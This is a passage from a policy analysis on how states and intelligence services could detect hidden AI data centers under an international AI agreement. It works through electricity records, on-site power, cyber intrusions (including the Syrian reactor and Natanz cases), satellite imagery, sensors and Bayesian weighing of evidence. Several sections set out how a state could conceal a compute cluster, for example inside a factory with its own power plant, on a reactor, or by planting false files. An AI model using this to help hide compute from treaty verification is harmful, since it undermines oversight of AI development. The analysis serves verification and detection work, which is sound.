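Reeves's power figures were useful because the CIA could use them to estimate how much uranium was being enriched. This method stopped working once countries adopted gas centrifuges, which need only a few percent of the electricity that earlier plants used for the same amount of enrichment. Better chips are also making data centers harder to detect from their power use, though more gradually, because they do the same computing with less electricity.

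At 1.3 kW each, 500,000 H100s draw 650 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses a 1.6-fold annual improvement in energy efficiency. At that rate, chips three years newer would do the same work with 650 ÷ 1.6³, or about 160 MW. In the 20 GW region above, the remainder would look suspicious with the older cluster but probably not with the newer one.

Parshall's figures for more recent Nvidia hardware suggest slower progress. An air-cooled server with eight B200 chips is rated at about 14.3 kW and has the computing power of 18 H100s, which works out to 0.8 kW per H100-equivalent. The GB200 NVL4, a liquid-cooled server with four AI chips of the same generation, needs about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent. Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022 and the newer chips in 2024, so efficiency rose about 1.3-fold a year with air cooling and 1.4-fold with liquid cooling.

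| Hardware | kW per H100-equivalent | Load of 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 1.3 | 650 MW |
| B200 server, air-cooled | 0.8 | 400 MW |
| GB200 server, liquid-cooled | 0.66 | 330 MW |
| Three years after the H100, at 1.4-fold a year | 0.47 | 240 MW |
| Three years after the H100, at 1.6-fold a year | 0.32 | 160 MW |

Two products are weak evidence for a long-term rate, and 1.6 may still be right over a longer period. The ratings also exclude the building's cooling, but servers usually run below their rating. At 80% of the rating, with another 30% for cooling, 500,000 H100s would draw about 660 MW at the meter, so the two corrections almost cancel. Cooling at a small improvised site would probably add more than that 30%.

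If an agreement tracks new chips from the factory, a hidden project has to keep running the chips it started with, and its electricity use per unit of computing power stays the same. If smuggling continues or a country makes its own chips in secret, the project could obtain better chips, and a load too small to worry about today could supply enough computing power to matter in three years.

### Power that never reaches the grid

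A data center with its own power supply may not appear in the grid's supply and demand figures. Parshall's analysis excludes such sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes it as feasible, though not easy, for a state to secretly arrange hundreds of megawatts for a distributed training run. It mentions naval reactors as one possible source. The United States has at least 100 of them, each able to supply tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

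Generating power on site creates other evidence, because the fuel must be delivered and nearly all of its energy ends up as heat. A gas turbine that converts 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn 325 MW of gas to supply a 130 MW data center. That is about 750,000 cubic meters a day, which in practice requires a pipeline. Diesel generators of the same efficiency would need about 25 tanker trucks of fuel a day. The site would give off 325 MW of heat in total, two and a half times as much as the same data center would on grid power.

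| Source of power | Effect on grid records | What would remain visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines or diesel generators | None, if the site has no connection | Pipeline or fuel trucks, hot exhaust, orders for turbines |
| A factory's own power plant | Lower exports to the grid, or higher purchases | Fuel use that no longer matches the factory's output |
| A small dam with a direct line | Electricity missing from the dam's usual sales | The line, and seasonal changes in output |
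| A nuclear reactor | None, if the site has no connection | Warm water or cooling towers, guards, specialist staff |

Reactors are the hardest of these to detect through fuel, since they can run for years without a delivery. A 130 MW reactor would still release about 260 MW of waste heat, in addition to the heat from the chips. Guards and secrecy would not be suspicious by themselves, because military reactors already have both.

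A factory with its own power plant offers better cover than a new site in open country. By Parshall's estimate, about 50 US industrial sites, including refineries, steel mills and chemical works, average 150 MW or more, and about half of them generate their own power. Such a site could supply 30 MW to hidden chips by selling less power or making less of its product. Parshall notes that grid operators meter the sales, and that production statistics and emissions reports would show the lost output. Those records are much less useful in a country where the same government collects the statistics and runs the project. Small dams have already provided this kind of cover for cryptocurrency miners. In its 2021 campaign against mining, China's planning agency specifically banned small hydroelectric plants from supplying miners directly.

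On-site power used to be so unusual for a data center that an order for large turbines might have revealed the site. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generation could make it normal. Even a site that buys all its electricity from the grid usually has diesel generators for emergencies. A turbine order is therefore a much weaker clue than it was, at least in the United States. Turbine orders could become useful again under an agreement, because inspectors could match each one to a declared site and investigate any that don't match. Baker and colleagues suggest using suppliers' records of other specialized data center equipment in a similar way.

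### Public records in the United States and China

The United States publishes enough data to make a rough comparison of a region's electricity supply and demand without spying. Many power plants report their output and fuel use to the Energy Information Administration every month, and utilities report their sales and customer numbers every year. State permits for generators are another source. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding projects through such permits, company filings and local news. One Texas permit file contained 312 pages on an OpenAI site under the name Longhorn Data Center.

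The US figures are weakest in how they classify customers. Federal statistics put data centers and cryptocurrency mines in the same "commercial" class as shops and offices, so an analyst can't look up their consumption separately and subtract it. Definitions also change. One Texas electricity retailer reported 315,197 industrial customers, up from 32,595 in 2018, while the companies that own the state's wires counted 24,776 industrial accounts.

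China regularly publishes electricity generation by province and consumption by broad sector, but these totals are too coarse to isolate a single site. It also announces where it wants data centers to be built. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) describes a national program with eight hubs and ten clusters, many of them in western regions with plentiful renewable energy. China reported 633 large and very large data centers in 2023, along with 60 centers for AI and 14 for supercomputing. An analyst could use such lists to subtract known sites, but the lists don't include how much electricity each site uses. One official target was for data centers to use 60% of their rack space. In a province with 2,000 MW of declared capacity, a rise in use from 60% to 70% would add roughly 200 MW, more than the load of 100,000 H100s.

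The Chinese authorities have much better data. State Grid, the largest utility, calculates losses for the small area that each local transformer serves and flags any area where they exceed 7% in a month. In June 2021, its Sichuan branch identified 26 cryptocurrency projects for closure. If China wanted to enforce an agreement at home, it could search in more detail than any foreign service could from outside.

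Other countries would need to see some of those records before they could rely on the result. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. That may be true of regional totals, but detailed flows would also reveal the consumption of military bases and weapons plants, which is why the Soviet censors taped over the meters. A government could also falsify the data it shared. To do so convincingly, it would have to alter the records of the hidden site, the substation feeding it and the power plants supplying it so that they still added up. The altered records would also have to match anything that foreign satellites or neighboring grid operators could measure.

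## Cyber operations and intercepted communications

A utility that gives other governments false electricity figures still needs the true ones to run its grid, and an intelligence service that breaks into its computers may find them. Builders, suppliers and ministries keep useful records too. Through a cyber operation, the service can copy thousands of documents at once without having to persuade an employee to risk leaking them. Signals intelligence can also reveal what people on a project tell each other. Even if they encrypt their messages, interception may show who is in contact with whom.

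But the service has to know whose computers to enter. It can't read the files of every construction firm in a large country, so cyber operations are usually better for checking a suspicion than for starting a search.

### What each target could prove

Few organizations would need to know a hidden site's location, size and purpose. The table ranks five kinds of target by how much their records would prove about each, with 1 as the best. The ranking is a rough judgment and assumes the project shares information only with those who need it.

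| Target | Useful records | Location | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Training logs, plans, staff lists | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Builders and equipment suppliers | Drawings, orders, delivery addresses | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Utilities | Connection requests, meter readings | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Chip makers and dealers | Shipments, serial numbers | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Officials | Budgets, instructions, letters | 3 | 5 | 2 |

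Builders are the first source to check for a data center's location because their trucks have to go there. Their drawings also show the cooling and power capacity, which limits how many chips the site can run, though the owner may leave half the site empty. Utilities may not know what the electricity is for, and chip makers may not know where their chips ended up.

An AI developer's training logs would come close to proving what a data center was used for, since they record what the chips computed and for how long. However, the researchers who wrote them may know the cluster only by a code name, so the logs may not reveal its location. Officials' letters could show that a government knew it was breaking an agreement, which no technical record would prove, but the letters might describe a plan that nobody carried out.

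*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves builders and utilities, the two best sources on a data center's location, off its list of targets. It treats financial intelligence separately and notes that a covert project might leave a substantial money trail. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, and banks, insurers and freight companies might all have records of the purchase.

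If the owner of hidden chips rents space for them, the landlord is another target. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) puts colocation, in which several companies keep servers in one building, at more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Landlords rarely advertise who their tenants are, but they have leases, access logs and electricity bills. Shah and Feldman worry about Chinese spying on American tenants, but the same records could help anyone looking for hidden chips.

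### Why network traffic is a weak search tool

Training moves enormous amounts of data, but almost all of it stays inside the building, so a large AI data center may not stand out by its internet traffic. Each H100 in one of Nvidia's standard servers has a 400 gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) network connection. For 100,000 chips, that adds up to 40 million Gb/s, four million times the capacity of a 10 Gb/s line to the outside.

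The site needs that outside line much less. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. At four bytes each, that is 60 terabytes of text, which a 10 Gb/s line could deliver in about 13 hours. The same line could send out the finished model, at two bytes per parameter, in 11 minutes. The text and the model would also fit on a few hard drives, so a site could train a model with no outside connection.

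A data center that answers users' questions needs a permanent connection but little bandwidth. If each eight-chip server produced 10,000 tokens a second, 100,000 H100s would send out about 4 Gb/s of text, as much data as a few hundred people use when watching 4K video. An ordinary data center that stores films for streaming could easily produce more traffic.

Scattered sites that train one model together are a partial exception. Suppose 20 sites with 100,000 H100s in total trained a model the size of Llama 3 and exchanged every update. Each site might have to send about 800 gigabytes (6,500 gigabits) a second, which a telephone company would notice. But in 2023 Google DeepMind published a training method, DiLoCo, that cut communication 500-fold. That would bring the average down to 13 gigabits a second, no more than a university might use. The original tests used models about a thousand times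 smaller, so the reduction may be smaller for a model of this size.

Encryption would hide the content of the traffic, but an analyst might still notice 20 addresses exchanging data on a regular schedule. A foreign intelligence service would need access to the country's internal networks to see this pattern, because traffic between two domestic sites need not cross a border. Baker and colleagues note that even with monitoring devices at declared sites, a tap placed further from the chips captures a smaller part of their communications.

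Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference in traffic at declared sites. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and restrict each group's outside connection, so that the chips could answer users but couldn't take part in a larger training run. This works only if inspectors can check the cables. A small connection at an undeclared site would reveal nothing.

### What a disconnected site still leaves behind

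Cutting a site off from the internet protects the computers inside it, but the delivery address is still in a cooling company's order records, and the new substation is still in the utility's plans. Workers may also carry phones, and even if they leave them at the gate, managers have to call suppliers.

A service is much more likely to get useful records when many outside organizations are involved. If it has a 10% chance with each organization, its chance of succeeding with at least one is 41% for five organizations and 88% for 20. This assumes that the chances are independent and that the service knows which organizations to try. A government that built the site with its own engineers and its own stock of chips could leave far fewer records and protect them all in the same way.

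Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how small a site satellites and power monitoring could find, but they make no estimate for cyber or signals intelligence, because an owner can suppress the evidence these methods rely on. A site's size probably matters less when analysts search stolen records than when they search satellite images, since an invoice for 1,000 chips is as readable as one for 100,000. But many more businesses place orders of 1,000, so analysts would have more unrelated invoices to rule out.

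### The Syrian reactor

The closest historical parallel is the nuclear reactor that Syria secretly built at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates. Stolen computer files reportedly revealed that it was a reactor, though several other kinds of intelligence had already drawn attention to the site.

According to the U.S. government's *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), information acquired since 2001 pointed to cooperation between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrian officials. By 2003, U.S. analysts thought the work was probably nuclear. In 2005 they learned of a project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region, searched satellite images and found a large, unidentified building. The images didn't show what it was for. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to disguise its shape, and analysts saw no massive power supply, ventilation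 or cooling system.

In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building during construction. They showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and the tubes for its control rods. Analysts matched windows, doors and a ventilation duct in the photographs to the satellite images, so they could be confident that the pictures came from that building.

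The officials refused to say where the photographs came from, and published accounts disagree:

- Makovsky (2012), in *The Silent Strike*, places the theft in Vienna in early March 2007. Agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the home where Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, was staying and copied about three dozen photographs from Othman's computer.
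- Der Spiegel's version, as quoted in The New Republic's *Uncovering Syria's Secret Nuclear Site*, has the Mossad getting into a Syrian official's laptop at a London hotel in late 2006. It contained construction plans, letters and hundreds of photographs.
- An account published by Ynet dates the London operation to July 2007. If that date is right, it can't be where the first photographs came from, because the United States already had them by then.

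There may have been more than one operation. In all three accounts, an official had left a computer unattended, and somebody had to follow the official and enter a room, so the work depended on traditional spying as much as on hacking.

It is also unclear how much intercepted communications contributed. Softpedia's *Computer Trojan Helped Expose Secret Syrian Nuclear Reactor* repeats Der Spiegel's report that in 2004 the NSA told Israel about an unusually large number of calls involving Pyongyang. According to Der Spiegel, Israel's signals intelligence unit then flagged Al Kibar. This account is hard to reconcile with the American officials' statement that in 2005 they knew only the region. The calls may have identified the site less precisely than the story suggests, or the officials may have been protecting a source.

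The two governments also describe the discovery differently. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* reports that Mossad director Meir Dagan revealed the reactor to the White House in April 2007, while American officials in 2008 emphasized their own earlier leads. Both accounts can be true, since the Americans had seen the building without knowing what it was. The JC's *Israel had never admitted to the 2007 air strike deep inside Syria* reports that Dagan told Israel's prime minister that Israeli intelligence had missed the construction for years.

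After the intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons, President George W. Bush wanted to be sure that the Israeli evidence was genuine. Makovsky reports that imagery analysts, Energy Department experts and an outside specialist all examined it. A separate CIA team then concluded: "If it's not a nuclear reactor, then it's a fake nuclear reactor." The photographs established the building's location and function, and the officials had high confidence that Syria was building a reactor. They had only low confidence that it was for weapons. They inferred that purpose because they could think of no other, but they hadn't found a plant to extract the plutonium or any work on a warhead.

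Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syria cleared the ruins and blew up what was left on 10 October. The United States did not inform the IAEA until late April 2008. Inspectors visited that June and found particles of processed uranium, along with graphite and steel. They also found buried high-voltage equipment, which helps explain why satellite analysts had seen no large power supply.

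Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military site and refused further access. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The IAEA relied heavily on satellite images, the capacity of the water pumps and its own samples, but it also used other organizations' records. Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can help concrete block radiation. It said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria stopped the deliveries after the bombing.

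Fuller confirmation came only after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad. In August 2026, with the new government's permission, inspectors uncovered cooling works consistent with a reactor, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). At another site, they had to tear down walls to reach about 73 tonnes of uranium metal. Syria had told them in July where to look. Most of the uranium was in fuel rods, and Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria* (2026) reports that the IAEA has now closed its inquiry. At the 2008 briefing, a reporter had asked where the uranium would come from, and the American officials had no answer they could share. The stolen files had exposed one building, but an important part of the program stayed hidden until a later government revealed it.

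### What spies collected from Huawei and Natanz

In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to describe an NSA operation against Huawei. The agency had entered servers at Huawei's headquarters and copied executives' emails, a list of about 1,400 customers and the source code of some products. It wanted to find out whether Huawei had ties to the Chinese army, and to use Huawei's equipment to spy on the countries that bought it.

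The published documents don't settle the question about the army, even though the NSA had access to Huawei, but they do show how much such an operation can collect. Der Spiegel reported a complaint in one NSA document that the agency had more Huawei data than it knew what to do with. Huawei is now a leading designer of Chinese AI chips, so a current customer list could help analysts check whether China had declared all its chips.

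The operation against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz collected more technical information. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel first used a program to map the plant's control computers and their connections to the centrifuges, then built Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges there. Neither government has officially acknowledged this. Ralph Langner, a German security specialist, found that part of Stuxnet's code matched centrifuges arranged in groups of 164, as they were at Natanz. Its designers therefore knew the plant's layout in detail.

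The control computers at Natanz reportedly had no internet connection. The security company Kaspersky traced the first infections to five Iranian companies, several of which supplied industrial equipment. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had supplied information about the plant and helped get the malware inside. If that is right, the attackers got past the plant's isolation through outside companies and a human source. They already knew where Natanz was, so the case shows how much spies can learn about a known site but doesn't show how they would find a secret one.

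### Does AI favor the searcher or the hidden project?

AI has made it much faster to find flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that some software maintainers had stopped offering rewards for reports of flaws because they received too many to handle. AI can help write patches, but organizations are often slow to install them because some can't easily shut down their systems and patches occasionally crash computers. Meanwhile, attackers can study a new patch to learn what it fixes, and AI helps them do this faster.

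Chinese attackers have also used Anthropic's models to run operations against real victims. Lohn says their tools were ordinary, but the AI could keep trying different approaches. That is a problem for defenders who rely on many imperfect layers of protection, because a persistent attacker may find a gap in each.

The argument that AI favors defenders is that most major intrusions exploited simple mistakes, such as default passwords, which AI could find across whole networks and help staff fix. AI could also speed up patching and help programmers write safer software. Lohn thought it was not yet clear whether attackers or defenders would gain. Attackers were mostly experimenting with AI, while defenders were starting to receive reports of more flaws than they could fix.

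In a search for hidden data centers, the defender slowest to install security patches may matter more than the average one. A government can assign its best people to protect one secret site, or disconnect the site from outside networks, but it would have more trouble making every contractor, freight company and local utility patch promptly. AI therefore probably helps searchers more with obtaining these organizations' records than with breaking into the site's own systems, unless the government moves all its suppliers onto a secure network of its own.

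The fall in the cost of reading stolen documents is easier to judge. An analyst who reads 500 emails a day would need more than 80 years to read 10 million. At a dollar per million tokens, a language model could translate and sort them for several thousand dollars. It would make mistakes, and if it wrongly flagged one email in a thousand, people would have to check 10,000 false alarms. Even so, it would relieve much of the problem the NSA had with Huawei's data.

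There may also be more information to steal. Lohn points out that companies are writing down knowledge that used to exist only in employees' heads so that AI systems can use it, and that some people now record all their conversations for the same reason. A disciplined secret project would forbid both practices, but its cooling contractor might still allow them.

### When spying looks like sabotage

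An intruder who wants to read a data center's cooling records may have to enter a network that also controls the cooling. Someone who discovers the intrusion can see that the intruder could disrupt the cooling, but can't tell whether they intend to. Shah and Feldman make a similar point about shared buildings, where the same flaws can let one tenant spy on another or disrupt its work. At Natanz, an attack did follow the mapping of the plant's computer systems, so a government that found foreign software in its AI data centers would have good reason to fear an attack.

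The United States has itself had to judge whether foreign hackers were spying or preparing an attack. In December 2020 Senator Dick Durbin called a Russian operation that used SolarWinds software "virtually a declaration of war", but about three weeks later US agencies said it appeared to be an intelligence-gathering effort. In February 2024 US agencies concluded with high confidence that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon were preparing to disrupt American infrastructure. They based this partly on the hackers' choice of targets, which had little value for ordinary spying.

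A search for hidden data centers could easily cause the same confusion, especially since some strategists openly recommend sabotaging a rival's AI projects. Utilities are a particularly dangerous target because a foreign presence in their networks could threaten hospitals and homes as well as the suspected site. An intelligence service could lower the risk by targeting billing records and suppliers' order books rather than control systems, but the victim might not notice the difference during a crisis.

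Stolen files can also be false. During the 2017 French election, Emmanuel Macron's campaign said it had set up fake accounts with fake content so that hackers would waste time checking what they stole. A state could do the same with drawings of a data center that doesn't exist. The American analysts could compare the Syrian photographs with independent satellite images. Analysts might similarly check drawings against a foreign manufacturer's delivery records. More documents from the same server would add little, because whoever planted one could have planted them all.

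Collection often ends when the other side finds out about it. In 1927 British ministers read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations. The Soviet Union switched to a much stronger code, and Britain could no longer read the most important Soviet diplomatic messages. After Kaspersky exposed the spying program Flame in May 2012, the security company Symantec saw Flame's operators order infected computers to delete it. An intelligence service that expects to need its access for years therefore has a reason to keep quiet about a small violation, even one it is sure of.

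## Combining the evidence and deciding how sure to be

Analysts have to decide whether the evidence points to a hidden data center before their government decides whether to reveal what its spies have learned. An agent may be lying, a steady electrical load may be a refrigerated warehouse, and a stolen drawing may show a building that was never built. Several clues about one place are much stronger evidence than one, provided they come from separate sources and no innocent explanation fits them all.

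Wasil and colleagues compare combined detection methods to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but few holes go all the way through the stack. This works only if the methods have different weaknesses. If a government put AI chips inside a factory that already had its own power plant and cooling towers, power analysts and satellite analysts might both miss them for the same reason.

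### From a lead to a finding

The first lead, whether a tip, a power anomaly or an intercepted call, often identifies only a region, as the early reports on the Syrian reactor did. Analysts can then narrow down the candidate buildings by checking which have a large enough power supply and by comparing satellite images from before and after the reported start of construction.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a small public example. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. The buildings they found there matched the design of an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. Amazon wasn't hiding the site and had used the design before, but a government's first secret data center might not look like anything in the analysts' files.

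Once analysts have a candidate, they can work out what else should be true of it. If an agent reports 10,000 H100s in a building, the building should have about 13 MW of electricity and enough cooling equipment to remove the same amount of heat. It helps to write these predictions down before ordering new images, along with what the analysts would expect to see at a cryptocurrency mine or a cold store. Rooftop fans would fit all three, so they would be weak evidence of a data center. The service can also give its imagery specialists pictures of several buildings without telling them which one the agent named, so they don't see a data center just because they expect one.

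People who did not do the original work should then argue for the innocent explanations, as a separate CIA team did with the Syrian photographs. They might try to show that the building is a bank's backup computer center. They should also check where each source got its information. If two explanations remain plausible, the service can look for the evidence that would best distinguish between them.

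### What satellite images add

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), gives similar guidance. A very large building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. The signs vary by country. In China, for example, substations are often inside a building.

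Epoch AI also uses the cooling equipment to estimate a site's power. Its researchers identify the type of equipment, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter. They compare these measurements with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the site can remove, then use that to estimate how much power the computers can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same figure.

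Other sites are harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that a site's true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. In practice, the estimates have been closer, at 77% to 118% of the reference value where one was available, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same values. It thinks an estimate of a site's computer power will be within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time. If analysts estimated 130 MW and could be off by a factor of two, the site could be running anywhere from 50,000 to 200,000 H100s.

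Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI's researchers first calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space, but a government that wanted to hide a site could accept the inconvenience.

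The share of the world's AI computing power on Epoch AI's map has grown quickly. The 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten use dates from November 2025, when 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted it. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Much of the increase probably comes from very large new sites. The 96 data centers now on the map have computers rated at a combined 15.1 GW, or about 157 MW per site. This record is good evidence that outsiders can measure large, openly built data centers, but much weaker evidence that they could find a secret one of 10 MW.

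The best test at that size used a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. They don't say how many larger sites there were, so it's hard to know how much to trust the perfect score. If there were 20, a classifier that finds 86% of such sites on average would still find all of them about 5% of the time. Four small sites are also too few for a firm conclusion, since a classifier that finds half of such sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. None of the sites in the sample had been disguised to fool a satellite.

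Heat images can show whether a building is in use, but an analyst who saw only the heat would have difficulty telling an AI data center from a bitcoin mine that uses the same amount of power. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of cooling systems and substations at work in what it called a major US data center. The site, in Rockdale, Texas, belongs to a bitcoin mining company.

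Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that outsiders can't easily learn from satellite images how many chips a data center has, what type they are, or how much power they use. FAS replies that images are still good enough for broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's results support FAS on power, at least for large sites. To identify the chips, however, Epoch AI usually relies on knowing who owns the building and which chips that company has been buying, and investigators of a secret site may not know either of these.

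### Sensors near the site

Cooling compressors and fans shake the ground, transformers hum, and computers give off radio waves. Koopmanschap and Barten see sensors for these signals as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search, because someone has to place them close to the site. The sensors could be especially useful for underground sites, which cameras can't see into, although the owner could dampen the vibrations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that methods for detecting underground work may not distinguish a data center from other construction.

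The most detailed public calculations of what sensors could detect are for an unusual hiding place, the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider 100,000 H100-equivalents in 75 to 100 sealed pods, drawing 150–200 MW. A satellite would probably not see their heat. The sea's surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3–0.5°C. If 200 MW of heat enters a stretch of water 100 meters wide and mixes to a depth of 10 meters, a current of just 0.17 meters per second is enough to keep the warming to 0.3°C:

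200,000,000 W ÷ (4,000,000 J/m³°C × 0.3°C × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 m/s

Currents along open coasts are usually faster than that. Sound is a little more promising, because the pods' transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater microphone could pick up the hum from 5–20 km away, so the searchers would probably have to place it inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. They also could not be sure of the source, because ships' generators, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. To confirm that the hum came from pods, they would probably need sonar images of the seabed, and a watchful navy could detect the vehicle taking those images.

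The cluster would be easier to find during construction. Searchers can track the ships that lay submarine cables, because there are only about 60 in the world, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the kind of power cable the cluster would need. Repairs would also be a problem for the owner. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about 47 a day. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it much easier to hide chips in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach them.

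### How small a site could analysts find?

The table summarizes Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of how detection gets harder as sites get smaller. It uses their rounded figure of 1 kW per H100.

| H100-equivalents | What is visible from outside | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (100 MW) | Very large cooling plant and power supply | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but searchers can't rule it out |
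| 10,000 (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a building of about 2,000 m² | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Searchers can't rule it out |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 (0.1 MW) | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign | Little for the owner to hide |

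The sharp change between 10,000 and 1,000 comes mostly from the cooling. Cooling towers are economical only above 5–10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings, so a row of them beside a 2,000 m² building would be suspicious. But Parshall puts the number of US commercial buildings at 5.9 million, nearly all of them below 18,500 m², which means about 180,000 of the smaller buildings have cooling towers. Analysts would have to rely on the size and layout of the towers, not just their presence. Air-conditioning units of the kind that could cool 100 H100s are on 43% of US commercial buildings, so seeing one would be almost worthless as evidence.

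Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that they have not investigated active concealment in any depth. They make no estimate for ground sensors, and they note that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public researchers don't know about. Outsiders have therefore shown they can find ordinary data centers at a size of 10,000, but a well-equipped intelligence service could perhaps find smaller ones, and a well-hidden site could go undetected at a larger size.

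They also describe satellite images and power records as independent, because a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. This is true of a new site on the public grid, but not of the chips in the factory with its own power plant. A government worried about one method would also presumably plan for the other.

A government searching its own territory could find much smaller sites. Parshall examined measured data from 796 buildings that use more than 50 kW on average. Only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month, as a building running AI chips around the clock would. The sample isn't representative, and a national model of US buildings contained almost none with such steady loads. But even if the same share applied to all 943,000 US commercial buildings that average more than 25 kW, inspectors would have only about 7,000 to visit.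 This method works only for clusters with their own electricity meter, and only if the searchers can get the meter data.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem shows how much each new piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Analysts multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the hidden site exists than if it does not:

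Final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose analysts initially estimate a 20% chance that a country has a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, perhaps because that many chips are unaccounted for. An agent then describes the site, power analysts find an unexplained load nearby, and an intelligence service intercepts a call about the site.

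| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 0.25 | 20% |
| Agent's report | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Unexplained load | 3 | 3 | 75% |
| Intercepted call | 5 | 15 | 94% |

Together, the three clues make it 94% likely that the site exists, though none is decisive alone. US intelligence agencies' standard term for that probability is "very likely".

Now suppose that the people on the intercepted call were only repeating what the agent had told them. The call would then add no evidence, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 75%, or "likely". If the analysts thought the call was equally likely to be independent or a repetition, the probability would be halfway between the two results, at about 84%.

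Even in published work, it is easy to mistake repetition of one source for independent evidence. Parshall writes that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 MW. *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten's online summary of their paper, puts the same threshold at 10,000 H100-equivalents. Parshall cites Koopmanschap and Barten, who rely on Clymer's classifier, so the three are not independent sources for the threshold.

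The likelihood ratios also depend on which alternative explanations the analysts consider. An unexplained load may be three times as probable with a hidden AI site as without one. But if the only realistic alternative were an illegal cryptocurrency mine, the load would be about equally probable either way, so its likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and the final probability to 83%. It is therefore worth paying a separate team to think of alternatives.

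A single source can also raise confidence only so far, however detailed its reports. If one informant in ten would invent such a story when no site existed, the likelihood ratio for the story can't exceed 10, even after a hundred reports from the same informant.

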